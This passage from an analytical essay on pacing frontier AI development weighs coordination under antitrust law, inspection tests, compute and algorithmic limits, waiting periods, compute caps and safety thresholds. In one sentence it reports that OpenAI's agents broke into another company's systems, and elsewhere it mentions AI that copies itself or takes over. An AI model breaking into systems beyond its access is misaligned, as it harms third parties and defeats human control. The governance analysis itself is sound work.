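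The law bans agreements, though, not similar behaviour. A company may slow down alone, watch what its rivals do, and speed up again if they don't follow. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium works this way, with no contract between the firms. But it is hard for companies to move from racing to pacing without discussing it. In 2006 American regulators took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, for describing, on a public call with analysts, the terms on which it would end a price war. They treated this as an invitation to collude. A chief executive who announces exactly how much delay his company would match takes a similar risk.

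Companies may also lobby together for a law, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. If Congress orders them all to wait 90 days between models, they need neither an agreement with each other nor an antitrust exemption. The president has a narrower tool, the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust claims when they coordinate at the government's request for national defence. The government used it during the Covid pandemic to let medical equipment suppliers work together. Competition law is therefore a much more serious obstacle to a private deal than to a public rule. For now, though, the companies have neither a public rule nor an exemption, and the accord they signed at the White House sets no limit on speed.

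### What would settle the question

The models' predictions differ, but some tests follow from them. The most useful test would show whether AI companies are racing because they think the risk is low or because they don't trust each other. Suppose every frontier company accepted evaluators who reported publicly whether it was keeping to its stated pace. If distrust is the problem, the companies should slow down once they can see the others doing so. If they kept racing despite having good information about each other, at least one of them probably thinks racing is worth the risk, and only a law would stop it.

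Governments could test inspection methods without signing a treaty. One team would try to hide a training run among the ordinary work of a large data centre, and another would try to find it using only the records and measurements a treaty would provide. After a few dozen attempts, they would have a measured estimate of the chance of detection and the time it takes, two of the numbers Gan had to assume. The United States and China could each run the test at home, then repeat it at one site in the other's country. If either refused to allow even one visit, that would be strong evidence that a treaty was unlikely.

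The incident channel will provide evidence sooner. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so another serious incident seems likely. A prompt warning from the country where it happens to the other, including details that embarrass one of its own companies, would be better evidence of cooperation than a summit statement.

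## Which parts of AI progress can be slowed, and for how long?

Even rivals who trusted each other completely would have to agree on what to slow. Developers build better models by using more compute, finding better methods and data, hiring good researchers and, increasingly, letting AI do the research. A rule that slows one of these can leave the others unaffected.

| Input | What outsiders can see | Who could limit it |
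|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, shipments and large data centres | A few suppliers, and the governments that control exports |
| Methods and data | Only what people publish or leak | Employers, journals and, at a cost to free inquiry, governments |
| Researchers | Where well-known people work, but not what they work on | Employers, governments, and the researchers themselves |
| AI models that do research | Almost nothing without access to the company | The company, or a regulator with staff inside it |

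AI models that do research are the hardest to monitor, even for invited evaluators. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company could redact anything confidential before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The reason is understandable, but the public has to take METR's word for a lot. Anthropic has also started publishing its own figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

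### Why training is the easiest thing to restrict

Very few companies can make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make nearly all the fast memory, and a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make virtually all the best chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a country cut off from these suppliers couldn't quickly replace them. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

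Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. Smugglers move some of them, small buyers own others, and armies may not want to say how many they have. A rule that covered only the frontier companies would also miss much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these companies probably use less than half of it. Still, most AI computing power is in fairly few large data centres, which governments could find.

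Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. The files that make up the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments would therefore only have to watch large clusters to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but once it was trained, they would have to watch small clusters everywhere, possibly forever, to restrict its use.

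Barnett warns that this difference depends on how AI is currently built. Reasoning models become more capable when they run for longer, so a company could reach a dangerous capability without another training run. But if that took enough chips, the company would have to use the large data centres that inspectors were already watching.

### How fast a fixed limit loses force

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on training compute, as the draft treaty warned. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

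The highest figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measures how much less compute later developers need to match an earlier model. A reader objected that some of the earlier models, such as Grok 3 and Llama, had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. The reader expected that excluding them would give a result close to previous estimates. This seems a good reason to treat 60 as an upper extreme, though a regulator worried about followers should care more about catch-up than about progress at the frontier.

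Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and researchers keep finding more efficient training methods at a steady rate. The table shows how long it would take before the same model could be trained within each of three limits on operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Under 10²⁵, the European threshold | Under 10²⁴, the draft treaty's ban | Under 10²², which the treaty leaves free |
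|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a regulator would have to cut the compute limit by five-sixths every year to keep its effect. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size would need about 200 years to train this model today, but only about 11 months after three years of progress at that rate.

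Anthropic's own figures suggest that methods have mattered more than many outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, the company's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

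*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would publish new methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. Another user replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the company's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The reply seems right. A run of that size would still occupy ten thousand chips for about four months, too many to hide in a basement, though inspectors have less room for error than Plan A assumed.

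### Do new ideas need chips?

Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his statements can be true, because researchers use chips to test their ideas. If they need those experiments, limiting research compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

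software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI quadruples research labour while the number of chips stays the same, progress roughly doubles. If the chips quadruple as well, progress quadruples. Cutting the chips to a quarter while labour stays the same slows progress to about 54% of its former speed. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because a company with more productive researchers would also have bought them more chips. The exponents, which set how much progress depends on labour and on chips, are one researcher's judgement, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

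*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. It reaches a stronger result because, in its model, new ideas depend entirely on compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, which people who fear recursive self-improvement expect.

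The evidence from past innovations is less encouraging for regulators. Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to train two leading open-weight models and estimated how much compute each had needed to develop. About half would still have been possible on a cluster of eight H100 chips. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations roughly doubled each year, so a strict cap might stop a larger share of future ones.

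Some methods are also useful only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with few chips could easily dismiss it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important innovations in a DeepSeek model were of this kind. Davidson still thinks this dependence on scale would do little to stop AI from accelerating its own development, given how companies probably measure their progress.

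A ban on certain ideas would also have to define them, and many of the gains don't come from clever algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes and datasets from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than a frontier run and left out reinforcement learning. But if data matters anything like this much, a ban would have to cover how people clean and select text, which is also routine work in search engines and libraries.

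Governments could also track and interview researchers, as they would under the draft treaty. Barnett thinks a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing, though some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Once AI can do the research by itself, tracking researchers will matter much less.

### What governments could lose for good

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments that don't want to restrain AI now could still do so later. Barnett lists 15 ways they could lose that option and judges how easily they could recover from each.

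| Barnett's judgement | Ways to lose the option |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches that need far less compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; effective training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
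| Reversible | Tampering with the devices that monitor chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

All five of the nearly irreversible losses involve knowledge or software, which are very easy to copy. A government can find a hidden data centre and switch it off, but researchers will still know how to train a model with a tenth of the chips.

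Some losses also cause others. Cheaper training leads to dangerous models, which can find still cheaper ways to train. Smuggled chips make every advance in training across small sites more dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one, and he treats existing models as falling short of that. Whether they do is now debatable, because AI already does so much of the work at frontier companies. If some of today's models qualify, governments have already suffered one of the losses he considers almost impossible to reverse.

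Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are. This argument applies at any time, in 2016 or 2036 as much as now. It is more persuasive for the cheap measures he recommends. Governments could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They could also limit exports of chipmaking equipment and pay for research on monitoring. None of these measures would slow AI, but without them governments might be unable to slow it later.

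### How much time the proposals would gain

Lifland has used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of several measures. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model may help with research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
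| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The same model produced the estimate of two or three days for Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. That figure is presumably so low because the company's other research continues. It can improve its existing models in the meantime and then start the delayed run with better methods.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small, which Lifland calls generous. The two-week figure assumes that a company keeps the wait in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic has not promised this, and its rule covers only models that advance the frontier. All the figures are medians of wide distributions. In these estimates, a wait delays the later milestone more, probably because each late model delays its successor.

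Larsen and Dean, two of Lifland's colleagues, propose a stronger measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. A company would log and classify every job on its chips, then publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself) by a year.

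A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research loosens as total compute grows. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's compute grows fourfold each year, 15% of next year's total is 60% of this year's. Under a 15% cap, a company that now uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research would be back at almost the same amount within about a year. A cap set as a share of the compute the company owned on a particular date wouldn't loosen this way.

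### Waiting periods, compute caps and safety thresholds

"No one knows what that means," Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains about the popular demand to pace AI. The economist Li Gan has at least put several versions into one model. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Its rival would need about a year to catch up if it stopped, so the regulator allows at most 12 months of delay. Gan sets each rule so that it uses up that year:

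| Rule | Setting that uses a year of delay | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Researchers may use only models at least 21 months old | Which model they use |
| Compute cap | 7.7% of compute for capabilities research, down from 50%, with 25% for safety research | How the company classifies each job |
| Safety threshold | A chance of catastrophe of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies | The risk itself |

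The first two rules largely determine how long development takes, whatever safety researchers discover, so how dangerous it turns out to be depends on their success. A safety threshold limits the danger instead, and the length of the delay depends on how well safety research goes.

A regulator can't always promise both safety and a short delay. Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the threshold allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months with all the company's compute, so the work would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, its original 18 plus the extra 12. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take 34 months, and no rule could meet both the threshold and the deadline.

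These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is much higher than most AI researchers expect. Gan finds that starting with a lower risk and lowering the threshold in proportion doesn't change how productive safety research would need to be.

Compute caps have a loophole, because a company could call capabilities work "safety research", and some work is both. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they use for safety research. This would discourage mislabeling, since a company would gain little from capabilities work that its rivals could read.

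Safety thresholds depend on measurements that are still poor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment risks. Tests of finished models have problems too, because the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and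 colleagues, 2026).

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that thresholds would fail in practice. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, and companies would press auditors to approve it anyway, so a dangerous model might pass. Thresholds also postpone action until the danger is close. Westover compares this to planning to brake near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He would rather start immediately with a six-month wait or a strict cap on research compute.

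In August, his colleagues had called a well-run threshold their best guess at the ideal system, because it rewards developers for choosing safer methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient. They also said it would need more preparation and be easier to abuse, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first. A regulator starting in 2027 could probably check which models researchers use, and perhaps how companies divide their compute, long before anyone could reliably measure the chance of catastrophe.

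One possible compromise is to combine rules. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs in case a company evades the cap. Governments could adjust the tax to slow development gradually as evidence came in, though they would have to guess how high to set it.

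### Would progress jump afterwards?

Bostrom and Carlsmith both warn that a slowdown could leave an overhang of unused chips and methods. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would lead to a jump in progress only if developers can catch up with where they would otherwise have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it.

Gan's equations show how large the effect could be. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. If a company pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual share of chips, it has four times as much compute as before and works twice as fast. Progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause then takes about 11. The year-long pause therefore delays the final milestone by about five months, and the most dangerous period goes by faster.

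A regulator could prevent most of this by ending the pause gradually. After a year, the company could repeat its original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. In Gan's scenario, a pause used for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the company then keeps to its original pace. If the company instead returns to its full share of chips after a similar pause, the chance is 20%, so a pause spent on safety research keeps most of its benefit despite the overhang.

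Better methods are harder to release slowly than chips. Developers who can't get more chips may also work harder on efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the chip time that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and on less powerful chips. If a chip shortage encourages more efficiency gains like this, developers could have both better methods and a large stock of unused hardware when the limit ends.

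By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would frighten investors and probably lead to an "AI winter" that would be hard to end. A large hardware overhang would then be unlikely, because investors who had lost faith would stop paying for new chips. Which outcome is more likely probably depends on how the pause is designed. Investors can plan for a short pause with a known end and would keep buying chips, but an indefinite one might well drive them away.

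*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody knows when extra time will be most valuable, and that pausing and restarting too early could leave people with less time later. This is a fair objection to a single short pause and a reason to prefer limits that governments can tighten and loosen.

### Would the time make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later risk. That is about 64% a year, near the top of the range Bostrom considered when calculating the best launch date. If the rate were much lower, even a long delay would achieve little.

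In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on how companies use it. Safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate if a company gives all its compute to customers, but at 2.16 times the usual rate if it moves the chips from capabilities research to safety research. The model assumes strongly diminishing returns, so putting every chip into safety research would give it 20 times as much compute but make it only 2.7 times as fast. This assumption is plausible, since safety researchers also need good ideas and people to judge the results.

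Amodei argues that recent models make safety research more productive, which is a reason to slow down later rather than earlier. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months. Starting a year's pause immediately is still best if everything researchers learn from early models also applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is after about nine months, but waiting reduces the final risk only from 30% to 27%. Gan's model therefore gives little reason to put off a slowdown and a strong reason not to wait until the end. After about 16 months, an ordinary month of delay does more harm than good, because the company spends it operating an AI model that is already dangerous.

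A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a company that takes the chips for this research from customers and uses more of them early on, so that every new capability arrives on schedule. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These are large reductions for no delay, but few people would accept the risk that remains.

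Larsen and Dean think the one-year delay they propose would most likely be too short to align AI and prevent it from taking over, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting. Westover would also use the time to protect models from foreign spies and develop better ways of assessing risk. Security work is more predictable than alignment research, because a company can hire engineers and test whether they keep intruders out. Nobody knows whether another year of alignment research would solve the problem.

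A company also might not use the time as it promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. An audited record of how companies use their chips would at least show whether the next such pledge led a company to move any chips to safety work.
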